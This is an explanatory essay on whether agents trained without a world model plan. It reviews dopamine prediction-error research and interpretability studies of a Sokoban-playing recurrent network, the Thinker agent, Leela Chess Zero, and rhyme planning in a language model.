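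Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that many dopamine neurons in macaques behave this way. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward, fired less when an expected reward did not arrive, and did not react to a fully expected reward. Other researchers have since replicated this result in several species. Dudhabhate and Costa add that many dopamine neurons, especially those that connect to other regions, have quite different patterns of activity.

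Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the mechanism in mice. They used light to activate neurons in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and measured the dopamine released there. These D1 neurons, named for the dopamine receptor they carry, seem to signal expected value. When their activity rose, dopamine rose briefly, and when it stopped, dopamine fell. The mice had not learned any task with this stimulation, so the temporal difference calculation seems to be built into the circuit.

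In continuous time, the value part of the temporal-difference error is

$$\frac{dV}{dt}+V\ln\gamma$$

If the value stays constant, the first term is zero. The second term is negative whenever γ is below 1, so steady stimulation should push dopamine slightly below its normal level. Campbell and colleagues observed this and estimated a discount factor of about 0.53 per second from the size of the effect.

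This is strong evidence that the brain can compute the error a model-free algorithm needs. It is weaker evidence about where the values come from, because the circuit responds to changes in whatever value the D1 neurons signal, and a planner could have calculated that value. The mixed signals that Daw and colleagues found in the human striatum would be unsurprising if both model-free and planned values reached such a circuit.

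Dopamine also responds to prediction errors unrelated to reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) presented rats with pairs of neutral cues. Cue A always came before B, and C before D, without any food. At first, all four cues triggered dopamine release. As the rats learned the pairs, the response to the predictable cues B and D fell faster than that to A and C. When the experimenters reversed the order in another group, the response to B and D returned immediately.

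An error in predicting reward can't explain this, since there was no reward to predict. Errors in predicting states would be useful for learning a transition function, but they would be equally useful for learning a successor table, whose update also compares predicted and actual states.

Later, Costa and colleagues paired B with food and then tested all the cues. The rats approached the food port more during A than during C, although neither cue had ever been followed by food. They must have connected A with B and B with food. When the experimenters switched off the orbitofrontal cortex just before the test, the rats no longer distinguished A from C, but they still responded more to B than to D. If replay had already given A a stored value like B's, we would expect the preference for A to survive too. This suggests that the rats made the connection during the test, although retrieving A's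 value may have required the orbitofrontal cortex for some other reason.

A third kind of error calls the link between habits and model-free learning into question. In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that habits don't involve values. On their account, an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a situation simply because it has taken that action there before. Habit strength, H, moves towards 1 for the action taken and towards 0 for the others. The error for the action taken is 1 − H. If a rat's habit strength for pressing a lever is 0.9, the error after a press is 0.1 whether the lever produces good food, spoiled food or nothing.

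*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) reports a signal like this in mice trained to turn left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine release in the rear of the striatum accompanied the turns. It decreased as the mice learned which turn followed which sound, and increased when an unfamiliar sound replaced a familiar one. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change it. Artificially triggering the release biased the mice towards repeating the same turn after the same sound.

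Learning from action errors alone can't discover which action earns a reward, because it strengthens whatever the animal does. Greenstreet and colleagues propose that reward errors find the right response and action errors then stabilise it. If they are right, a rat that keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food after long training may have no Q-value for the lever. Devaluation would still show that the rat's presses don't depend on how much it wants the food, but model-free reinforcement learning would not be the explanation.

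### What choices can establish

How each kind of learner does on these tests depends on details that an experimenter usually can't observe:

| Learner | Spoiled reward | Choices in the original two-step task | Changed transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | fails | model-free | fails |
| Stored values, with the last result as part of the state | fails | model-based | fails |
| Stored values with ample replay | passes | model-based | passes |
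| Successor table | passes | model-based | fails |
| Planner that updates transitions slowly | passes | model-based | fails at first |
| Planner | passes | model-based | passes |

The two-step task distinguishes only the simplest learner from the rest. Changing the transitions is a more informative test, but an animal or a network could fail it for at least four reasons, one of which is that it plans with an outdated model. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that it has no model.

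Success is more informative. If a learner makes the right first move after experiencing a change only at a later step, it must have combined information about where that move leads with information about what now happens there. The learner combines this information itself, whereas in P-learning and the betting procedure an outside observer does so. Passing the test is therefore evidence that the learner has stored information about transitions and that this information affects its choices.

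A learner could pass the test by replaying past steps before the choice, so the test doesn't show what form the information takes or when the learner uses it. To find out, researchers have to control what happens between the change and the choice, or interfere with the brain at a particular moment, as Costa and colleagues did.

Both are easier with an artificial network. If its weights are frozen and it has no replay buffer, its stored values can't change between choices, so any adjustment must happen in its activity. The network could still have memorised a response to each result, like the four in the two-step task. Researchers can test for this by changing which screen each symbol usually leads to. If the transitions were the same in all the training runs, a network that had memorised the four responses would now choose the wrong symbol after every result.

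## Planning found inside networks trained without a model

In 2019, researchers at DeepMind used a model-free algorithm to train a network on Sokoban, a puzzle that seems to require looking many moves ahead. Several groups have since examined the activity and weights of such networks in unusual detail. Because the weights stay fixed after training, any plan for a new puzzle must form in the network's activity, where researchers can read and change it.

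### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes until each one stands on a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner can never leave it, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and 8×8 squares inside the outer walls. The agent sees the whole board, and no move has a random outcome. Its reward is 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and 10 for completing the level, with a small penalty for each step.

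*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM* (DRC). Each layer is a grid with the same layout as the board and holds 32 numbers for every square. A *channel* is one of these 32 numbers taken across the whole grid. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. It also receives a summary of the whole grid, so information can cross the board quickly.

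The version that researchers have studied most has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move:

$$s_t=f\big(f\big(f(s_{t-1},i_t),i_t\big),i_t\big)$$

Here i_t encodes the current board, s_t contains the activity of all three layers, and f is one pass through them. The network makes three passes per move, which gives it nine layers of computation. It carries its activity over to the next move, so it can continue an unfinished calculation. A final module turns the activity of the last layer into a probability for each move and an estimate of the state's value.

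The training algorithm is a policy-gradient method, like PPO, and never asks the network to predict the next board.

### Behaviour that looks like planning

Guez and colleagues defined planning by an agent's behavior, regardless of its internal workings. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from relatively little data, and perform better when given more time to compute.

The DRC did all three. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels. A large feedforward network, which has no memory, solved 96%, and an agent that used a learned model to simulate 15 steps ahead solved 84%. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, the DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5%. When trained on only 10,000 levels, it solved 6.5% fewer new levels than familiar ones, while a version with one layer and one pass solved 33.5% fewer.

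To test whether extra thinking time helps, Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agents received no new information, but their networks kept running. They then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

The gain from thinking time is the most interesting of these results, but it might not come from planning. The network starts each level with no stored activity, and its layers mostly pass information between neighbouring squares. A few more passes might therefore help any calculation that connects distant parts of the board, even if it doesn't involve evaluating a sequence of moves.

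### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside the network instead. By their definition, an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

- It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

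This is decision-time planning without the usual requirement of a separate world model. MuZero meets the conditions because its designers built in a dynamics function and a search procedure. A DRC agent would have to learn both, in whatever form its layers allow.

Bush and colleagues trained their own three-layer, three-pass agent for 250 million steps, and it then solved 97.3% of new levels. They looked for a plan in its activity, watched how the plan changed as the network ran, and altered the plan to see whether the agent followed the altered version.

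### Reading the plan

To find a plan, researchers have to guess what form it takes. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network stores its plan square by square, because what happens on a square in Sokoban depends on the squares around it. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent will next step onto it and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. Each answer is up, down, left, right or never, and can be determined only from the rest of the run.

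They trained linear probes to answer these questions from the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square. If g is the list of these numbers, the probe gives each answer k a score

$$l_k=w_k\cdot g$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. The weights w_k are all that the probe learns. With five answers, it has only 160 of them, which leaves little room for working out a solution itself.

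Bush and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 if the probe finds every square with a given answer and never gives that answer for any other square. Averaged over the five answers, the best one-square probes score about 0.85 for the agent's movements and 0.93 for the boxes. Probes that receive the same square of the board itself, instead of the network's activity, score about 0.23 and 0.25. This is a fairly weak baseline, because a single square of the board contains almost no information about routes, but probes that receive a 3×3 patch of the board still score only 0.46 and 0.52. The plan therefore meets Li and colleagues' condition for something the network has learned, at least against these baselines, because an equally simple function can't extract it from the input.

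The plan is a map of arrows, which does not fully specify the order of moves. It may show that the agent will push one box left and another up, but not which push comes first. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on the activity of a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes, but did only slightly better than probes given the board. The agent does not seem to plan by listing its moves in order.

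The map can still cover moves many steps ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained similar probes on another DRC network. Their box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

### How the plan develops

A network could produce such a map in a single pass, by recognising what kind of level it is in. To test for this, Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra passes. They read the plan after each pass, and the F1 scores rose over these passes. The scores compare the plan with what the agent later did, so their rise shows only that the plan was approaching the one the agent would follow. Since this agent solves nearly all ordinary levels, the final plan was usually a good one.

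In individual levels, arrows spread forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often for several boxes at once. Sometimes a short route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it. In other levels, the network changed which box it assigned to which target. The plan also changed when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, which never happened in training. Bush and colleagues take these examples as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. The examples fit that interpretation, but a series of rules of thumb could also replace one set of arrows with another.

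The plans also became readable at about the time in training when extra thinking began to help. Bush and colleagues saved the network after every million steps for the first 50 million and found a strong correlation between how readable the plans were and how much extra thinking helped. Many other abilities improve over the same period, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one depends on the other.

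Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent sometimes gives itself more time to plan by walking in a small circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was still poor. At the start of a circle, the plan's F1 score was about 51%, compared with 68% at similar moments when the agent wasn't circling. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 when the agent wasn't circling.

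They then forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, which removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. These results are hard to explain unless the agent circled mainly to gain computing time.

Waiting also changed what the agent did next. In levels that it solved only with extra thinking time, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without it, which could block the other boxes. The agent avoided this mistake when it waited for six steps.

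### Changing the plan

The network might contain a readable plan that its choices don't depend on, like the unconnected hidden unit in the earlier maze example. To test this, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and watched what the agent did. They added a probe's weights to the network's activity on a particular square:

$$g'=g+w_k$$

The score for answer k then rises by w_k · w_k, which is always positive. If the network decodes its plan roughly as the probe does, it should now act as if answer k were correct.

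They designed levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent would normally solve by the short route. In half the levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. Rotating and reflecting 25 designs of each type gave 200 levels per type. The intervention marked squares on the short route as "never" and placed a single arrow at the start of the long one, leaving the network to fill in the rest. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

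For comparison, Bush and colleagues did the same with random directions of similar size. These are the success rates:

| Layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random interventions worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between directions. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The trained probe redirected boxes only 25 percentage points more often than random directions did in the first layer, but about 76 points more often in the third. For the agent's own path, the difference was at least 60 points in every layer. In examples that Bush and colleagues displayed, the decoded plan also changed to the long route, so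 the agent was following a new plan and not just avoiding certain squares.

Levels with two ready-made routes are a fairly gentle test. Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult standard levels instead, and tried to make the agent or a box go in some other direction at arbitrary moments. Adding the probe's weights was too crude for this, so they made the smallest change to the activity h that raised the score to a chosen level α:

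$$h'=h+\frac{p}{p\cdot p}\max(0,\;\alpha-h\cdot p)$$

Here p contains the probe's weights for the new direction. The interventions also set the scores for the other directions to zero. They worked in 49.3% of cases for boxes and 7.1% for the agent's own movements.

In many of the failures with boxes, the network did not make a push that would have got the box stuck against a wall. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rates rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. They suggest that changing only one square leaves the rest of the plan in conflict with it. Once they stopped intervening, the network usually found and followed a better plan.

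The probes for the agent's movements thus predicted those movements well but, in these levels, were poor at steering the agent. A probe learns to use any activity correlated with the right answer, including activity that plays no part in the agent's choice. One has to examine the network itself to find out which activity affects the choice.

### How the weights build a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of a DRC network, 32 in each layer. They found that many channels represent the plan directly, so researchers can read it without training a probe. For example, one channel is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

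They identified 59 *path channels*: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, some represent the next move or the positions of objects, and 21 had no clear meaning. Some path channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others between about 10 and 50. This division partly makes up for the map not recording the order of moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over.

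To test the classification, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the state a group of channels kept from the previous step. The network could still recompute those channels' activity from the current board, but it could not use them to carry a plan forward.

| Channels with erased memory | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
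| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |

Erasing 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the 37 non-path channels, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Changing the channels directly also steered the agent more reliably than the probes had. In a similar test, changes to the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases and changes to the agent channels in 53.2%. The rate was lower for the agent channels because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

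The plan can be read from single channels, so the weights between channels show how the network builds it. The input activates a few arrows next to boxes and targets. Other weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call *plan extension kernels*, then copy each arrow to the next square along the path, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target.

A simplified corridor shows how this works. Suppose that a box stands on square 1 and its target is square 7. The plan needs an arrow to the right on each of the squares 1 to 6:

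| Update | Squares with an arrow to the right |
|---|---|
| Start | 1, 6 |
| After one | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| After two | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Extending the path only from the box would take five updates. Other weights let a path turn a corner by copying activity from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. These weights are weaker than the ones for going straight, so the network tends to continue a path in a straight line where it can.

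If there is a wall on square 4, the network places negative activity there, which stops the path. The weights that extend arrows backwards also copy the negative activity backwards, to square 3 and then to square 2. This erases the dead end back to a square where the path can go another way. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the process to backtracking in a search algorithm. When they made the negative activity at a wall positive in a large test level, the network no longer erased the dead end, and its plan went straight through the wall.

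They repeated this test at places in 512 levels where a path had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. Reversing the sign of that activity preserved the path in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. In the short-term channels, negative activity also helps the network choose between routes.

The network makes that choice through competition between its direction channels. When two directions are active on the same square, each channel inhibits the others, and the one that starts slightly stronger soon suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, but one disappeared within two steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

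In 2024, they had tentatively concluded that the network does not search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest value. They had looked for a value represented for each plan and not found one, and the thinking time a level needed did not match the work a standard search algorithm had to do. The competition between routes changes part of this account, because the network can clearly hold two candidate paths at once and drop one.

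But the network usually picks the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, not because it compares the routes' total reward as a conventional planner would. Every step in Sokoban reduces the reward, yet the activity along a path doesn't decrease with its length. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this in a level with one route of 13 steps and another of 7. When they edited the starting activity so that both routes were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one, which arrived with stronger activity. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter.

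So the network evaluates its plans in a limited sense. When it detects that a path runs into an obstacle, it removes the path, and it favours paths that connect a box to a target quickly. This meets Bush and colleagues' condition, which doesn't specify how detailed the predicted consequences must be, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who expects a planner to estimate the reward of each alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the activity as similar to a Q-value and even call the network a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself optimises for a goal.

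They also used their account to fix a failure. The network could not solve a simple zigzag level on boards of 16×16 squares or larger because activity faded along very long paths. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve such levels on boards up to 25×25 squares. With larger factors, the plan could get stuck in a loop.

The main analysis covers one network, but Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same structure in four others trained from different random starting points. An automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, along with weights that extend paths in both directions and, in most cases, a clear pattern of competition. The method is less thorough than inspection by hand, but the results make it unlikely that the original network was a fluke.

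### Which parts of a transition model the network has

A full transition function for Sokoban would give the complete next board for any board and move. Taufeeque and colleagues found only parts of one:

| Rule of the game | Mechanism in the network |
|---|---|
| A push moves a box one square in that direction | Weights that extend a path by one square |
| Walls block movement | Negative activity at walls |
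| The agent pushes from the square behind the box | Weights that copy a planned push to that square |
| Moving one box can open or close a route for another | No known mechanism |
| The whole board changes in a definite way after each move | No known mechanism |

The mechanisms in the first three rows are enough to count as a represented model of part of the dynamics, since one can read from the weights where a push will take a box. The network also uses this model, because its plans depend on the extension weights and the negative activity, and its moves depend on its plans. Nobody has shown that agents use the models recovered by P-learning or the betting procedure.

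Nobody has found activity in the network that represents what the board will look like after, for example, five moves. The network seems to trace routes across the present board rather than represent a series of future boards. After each real move, it uses the new observation to delete the arrow for that move. It thus relies on the world to keep track of the current state, an approach Brooks would probably have approved of.

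Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why slightly reshaping an obstacle or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan. An undiscovered mechanism might predict how boxes get in each other's way. The network could also rely on rules of thumb and replan when a route turns out to be blocked.

The model is part of the fixed weights, which limits how the network can adapt. If a new wall appears, it shows up in the network's input and the network plans around it. If the rules changed so that each push moved a box two squares, the extension weights would presumably still extend paths by one square, and the network would need more training. The planner in the two-exit maze could handle a change in the dynamics by replacing an entry in its table.

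### Other networks and other games

The DRC is unusually well suited to Sokoban. Its layers have the same layout as the board, each update connects neighbouring squares, and the same weights apply everywhere. Sokoban's rules are also local, identical on every square and deterministic, so extending a path by one square is about the simplest thing such a network could learn. These features also make the plan easy to find, because researchers know which activity corresponds to each square. A network without them might not learn the same method, and if it did, researchers might not detect it.

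Bush and colleagues also tested two somewhat less ideal cases, an agent with one layer and nine passes per move, and another with nine layers and one pass. The nine-layer agent is an ordinary recurrent network except for its grid layout. Both agents had readable plans that improved with thinking time, and interventions changed their routes. With five extra steps, the nine-layer agent solved 5.3% more medium levels, but the single-layer agent solved only 0.8% more.

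Bush and colleagues also trained a *ResNet*, a feedforward network, with 24 blocks of layers. It has no memory from one move to the next, so any planning has to happen between its first layer and its last. The plan for the boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block and the plan for the agent up to about the sixteenth, so the network may plan where the boxes should go before it plans the agent's route. In two of the four levels they displayed, the plan was successful by the tenth block. Interventions worked best in the first block, even though the probes were more accurate later on, perhaps because the outline of the plan forms early. The ResNet shows that planning of this kind doesn't need recurrence, but its layers still have the layout of the board.

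The evidence is much thinner in Mini PacMan, a game in which a DRC agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues first tried to decode the agent's future movements as they had in Sokoban, and found little. After some experimenting, they had more success decoding the squares it would visit in the next 16 steps. These squares mostly formed connected paths, often leading to a pill or a ghost that the agent could eat. But the scores were relatively low, and the agent often changed large parts of its plan. Bush and colleagues think the features they looked for only approximated what the agent was representing, and they call the results very preliminary. Trying several features until one works also makes a chance success more likely. They left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

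Research in 2026 has mostly stayed close to the original case. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained new Sokoban agents that go through their layers only once per move. Agents that carried their activity over from one move to the next did best with two to four layers, while those that started afresh at each move did worse and needed more layers. They then used Bush and colleagues' probes to compare two recurrent agents that performed almost equally well. At first, the four-layer agent's plan included more of its future movements, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves. One would expect this if a network can spread its planning over several moves, although the probes alone don't establish that the plans controlled the agents.

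In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) checked the original findings by giving a trained Sokoban agent to a group of AI research agents. They asked the research agents whether it forms internal plans, but withheld the published results. Du and Chung had divided these results into 11 findings, and the research agents recovered an average of 8.33 over three runs. They were best at finding plans with probes and weaker at steering the Sokoban agent, and they did not discover that it plans in both directions.

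A fresh investigation reached many of the same conclusions, which is reassuring. It was not entirely independent, since Chung had also worked on the original study and the question mentioned internal plans. The language models behind the research agents may also have been trained on the published paper. But that exposure can't fully explain the agreement, because other research systems built on some of the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

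The best-known evidence from another kind of network comes from chess. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that the policy network of Leela Chess Zero represents future moves and that its choice of move depends on them. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position. Leela is not a model-free agent, however. Like AlphaZero, it was trained to imitate the results of a planner, a tree search that used the rules of chess.

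Leela shows that findings from interventions may not generalise. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network gets wrong and argues that its look-ahead works normally there, but learned preferences for certain moves override it. A network's plan can therefore determine its move in the positions researchers chose for their tests, while an equally good plan fails to do so in others.

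## When to say that a deep reinforcement-learning agent plans

Researchers have studied the weights of very few agents as closely as those of the DRC. For most other agents, people use how the agent learned or how well it performs to judge whether it plans. Both arguments are incomplete because they don't examine how the agent computes its actions.

### The argument from training

Someone who reasons from the training method might argue as follows:

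1. A model-free algorithm produced the agent.
2. The agent therefore has no model of its environment.
3. Planning requires a model.
4. The agent therefore doesn't plan.

An agent is called model-free because of how it was trained, so the label doesn't establish whether the finished network has a model. To conclude that it has none, we have to assume that training can't produce a model unless a programmer designs it to.

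This is true of a Q-table. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, note that a table which learns every output separately can never carry out a search of its own. But it isn't true of all deep networks, because the DRC's weights encode where a push will take a box. We can't even infer from the training rule what the designers built in. TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues discuss, learns by Q-learning, but its designers built a tree search over predicted states into the network that calculates the Q-values.

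If planning requires a model, whether an agent plans depends on how much that model has to cover. Nobody has found a prediction of the whole next board inside the DRC, so someone who requires a complete transition function can still deny that it plans, although few human plans would meet that requirement either.

The training method is still some evidence of whether an agent has a model. Model-free training doesn't require a network to make predictions, so the network will learn to make them only if they help it earn reward. Predictions don't help in a small maze that never changes, so it is reasonable to presume that an agent trained there has no model until someone finds one.

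### The argument from competence

People who are impressed by an agent's abilities tend to argue in the opposite direction:

1. The agent is competent at many different goals.
2. An observer can therefore compute the transition function from its choices.
3. The agent therefore contains a model.
4. The agent therefore plans.

Richens and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an observer can recover a model of the environment from an agent's policy. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this model, as planning would require. Using a model isn't enough either, since Dyna uses one to generate simulated experience for training but can then choose actions without looking ahead. To say that an agent plans, we need evidence that its choices depend on the model and that it forms and evaluates sequences of actions before it acts.

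Limits on memory and computation might make up for some of this missing evidence. Hubinger and colleagues think that a DQN agent that played chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. They offer a toy model of why training might favour search. Training has a total amount of "optimization power" P, measured by how many times it can halve the set of candidate policies. It spends f(x) of this on producing an agent that can do x halvings for itself in each situation, and spreads the rest over N situations that each need a different policy. Each situation then receives

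$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². In a uniform environment with two situations, the best x is 1, and search raises the total only from 500 to 500.5. In a varied environment with 60 situations, the best x is 30, and search nearly doubles the total, from about 16.7 to about 31.7.

Sokoban fits this description, since nearly every level is new. But nobody knows what f looks like for a real network, and Hubinger and colleagues call their own assumptions questionable. They also point out that gradient descent has to reach the search algorithm by small improvements, and half a search algorithm may be useless. So competence in a varied environment is a reason to look for planning, but it isn't enough to conclude that the agent plans.

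### What each kind of evidence can supply

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour after a change | The agent combined what it knew about separate steps | Whether it did so while choosing or had already updated stored values |
| Recovery from values or choices | The agent's outputs carry information about the transitions | Whether the agent represents or uses this information |
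| Probing | The network's activity encodes future actions or states | Whether the agent's choices depend on that activity |
| Intervention | The choices depend on the activity in the situations tested | How the network produced it, and what happens elsewhere |
| Reading the weights | How the network builds and rejects plans | Any mechanism that nobody has understood yet |

Probing and intervention together can show that an agent has a plan and follows it, but not that it evaluated the plan. A network that had memorised a route for each familiar level could also store the route in readable form and follow an edited version of it. To rule this out, researchers have to change what a plan would lead to, for example by adding a wall, and check that the network drops the plan before it walks into the wall. Bush and colleagues ran this test on the DRC, and later analysis of the weights showed how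 the network drops such a plan.

It seems about right to say that an agent plans if it has candidate sequences of actions before it acts, if it revises them based on what they would lead to, and if changing these sequences changes what it does. The agent doesn't need a separate module for any of this.

### A model-free learner with a model to consult

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) makes a learned model part of a model-free agent's environment. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps in the model. At each step it picks an action to try and decides whether to return to the real position afterwards. It then receives a predicted reward, a value estimate and a summary of the routes it has tried so far. It must return to the real position after at most five steps along one route. Only real moves earn reward, so the agent must learn for itself whether and how to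 use the imaginary steps.

The agent usually learns to use its imaginary steps. In one Sokoban level, it tried four routes in imagination, which ended with predicted returns of 6.39, 6.45, 7.56 and 6.01. It then followed the third route, which had the highest predicted return, for its next five real moves. After 50 million steps of training, agents of this kind solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the model. A trained agent also solved fewer levels when Chung and colleagues allowed it fewer imaginary steps.

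Unlike standard Monte Carlo tree search, the agent went back to the real position when an imagined push had made the level unsolvable. When Chung and colleagues removed both its memory and the summary of earlier routes, it failed to learn to plan, presumably because it couldn't compare routes.

This is decision-time planning, so the argument from training gives the wrong answer even though no part of the planning is hidden. The rule that updates the agent is model-free, but the whole system is model-based. Chung and colleagues describe their method as a way of converting a model-free algorithm into a model-based one. The agent's network needn't contain a transition function, because it receives the predictions as input. It learned how to search, and a separate network learned the dynamics, whereas the DRC had to learn both.

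Such an agent may also plan in one game but not in another. In the Atari game Q\*bert, the agent gained nothing from the model. It decides which way to jump only once every five or more actions, so a five-step plan covers about one real decision. We would need a separate test, such as feeding the agent false predictions, to find out whether it used the model in that game.

### A chess network that learned from search

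Leela Chess Zero's policy network learned from a tree search but can pick a move in a single pass without one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network does anything like look-ahead during that pass in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

The researchers used chess puzzles with one winning line, in which the third move is the player's second, made after the opponent's reply. They changed each position slightly so that a different move became best, then copied the network's activity on the changed position into its run on the original, one square at a time. In the middle layers, copying the activity for the third move's landing square had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, was equivalent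 to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

Leela is a transformer, a network whose *attention heads* pass information between squares. One head often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues deleted this connection, one number out of about 1.5 million. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Other heads connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. These heads encode where a piece could go next, which is part of a transition function. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the information flowing out of the third move's landing square through the heads for the relevant piece, the effect was at least that large in 60% of longer puzzles. A probe could also predict that landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

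Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't, and followed only one line of play. Cruz took positions with two good lines and disturbed the square of the third move in one of them. This often made the network favour the first move of the other line, as one would expect if it were comparing the two lines. Cruz leaves open whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Given these interventions, the difference isn't obvious, except perhaps that a planner would cope with slightly different rules, which Cruz suggests testing.

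The puzzles that Leela fails are harder to classify. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied cases where the winning move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the final output. In 97% of them, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it chose. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from cautious play, it solved 71.7% of a separate set of such puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, deleting the look-ahead connection reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the plan influenced the output, but not enough to make the network choose that move. An agent can plan without acting on its plan, so we should distinguish the claim that it plans from the claim that it acts on the plan.

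Leela isn't a counterexample to the argument from training, because its training wasn't model-free. But it does show that a network can learn part of a search algorithm and run it in one forward pass. The network that supplies MuZero's policy prior may also have learned to look ahead this way, without using the dynamics function.

### Language models

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Developers then usually tune it with reinforcement learning, often using policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The label "model-free" fits only the reinforcement-learning stage, so the argument from training doesn't apply.

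It is odd to look for a transition function in a language model, because if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the next state is just the text with that token added. To plan a line of verse, the model only has to predict its own later choices. When it uses tools or talks to people, the next state also depends on their replies, which it can't know in advance.

Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because a poet may pick the last word of a line first. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

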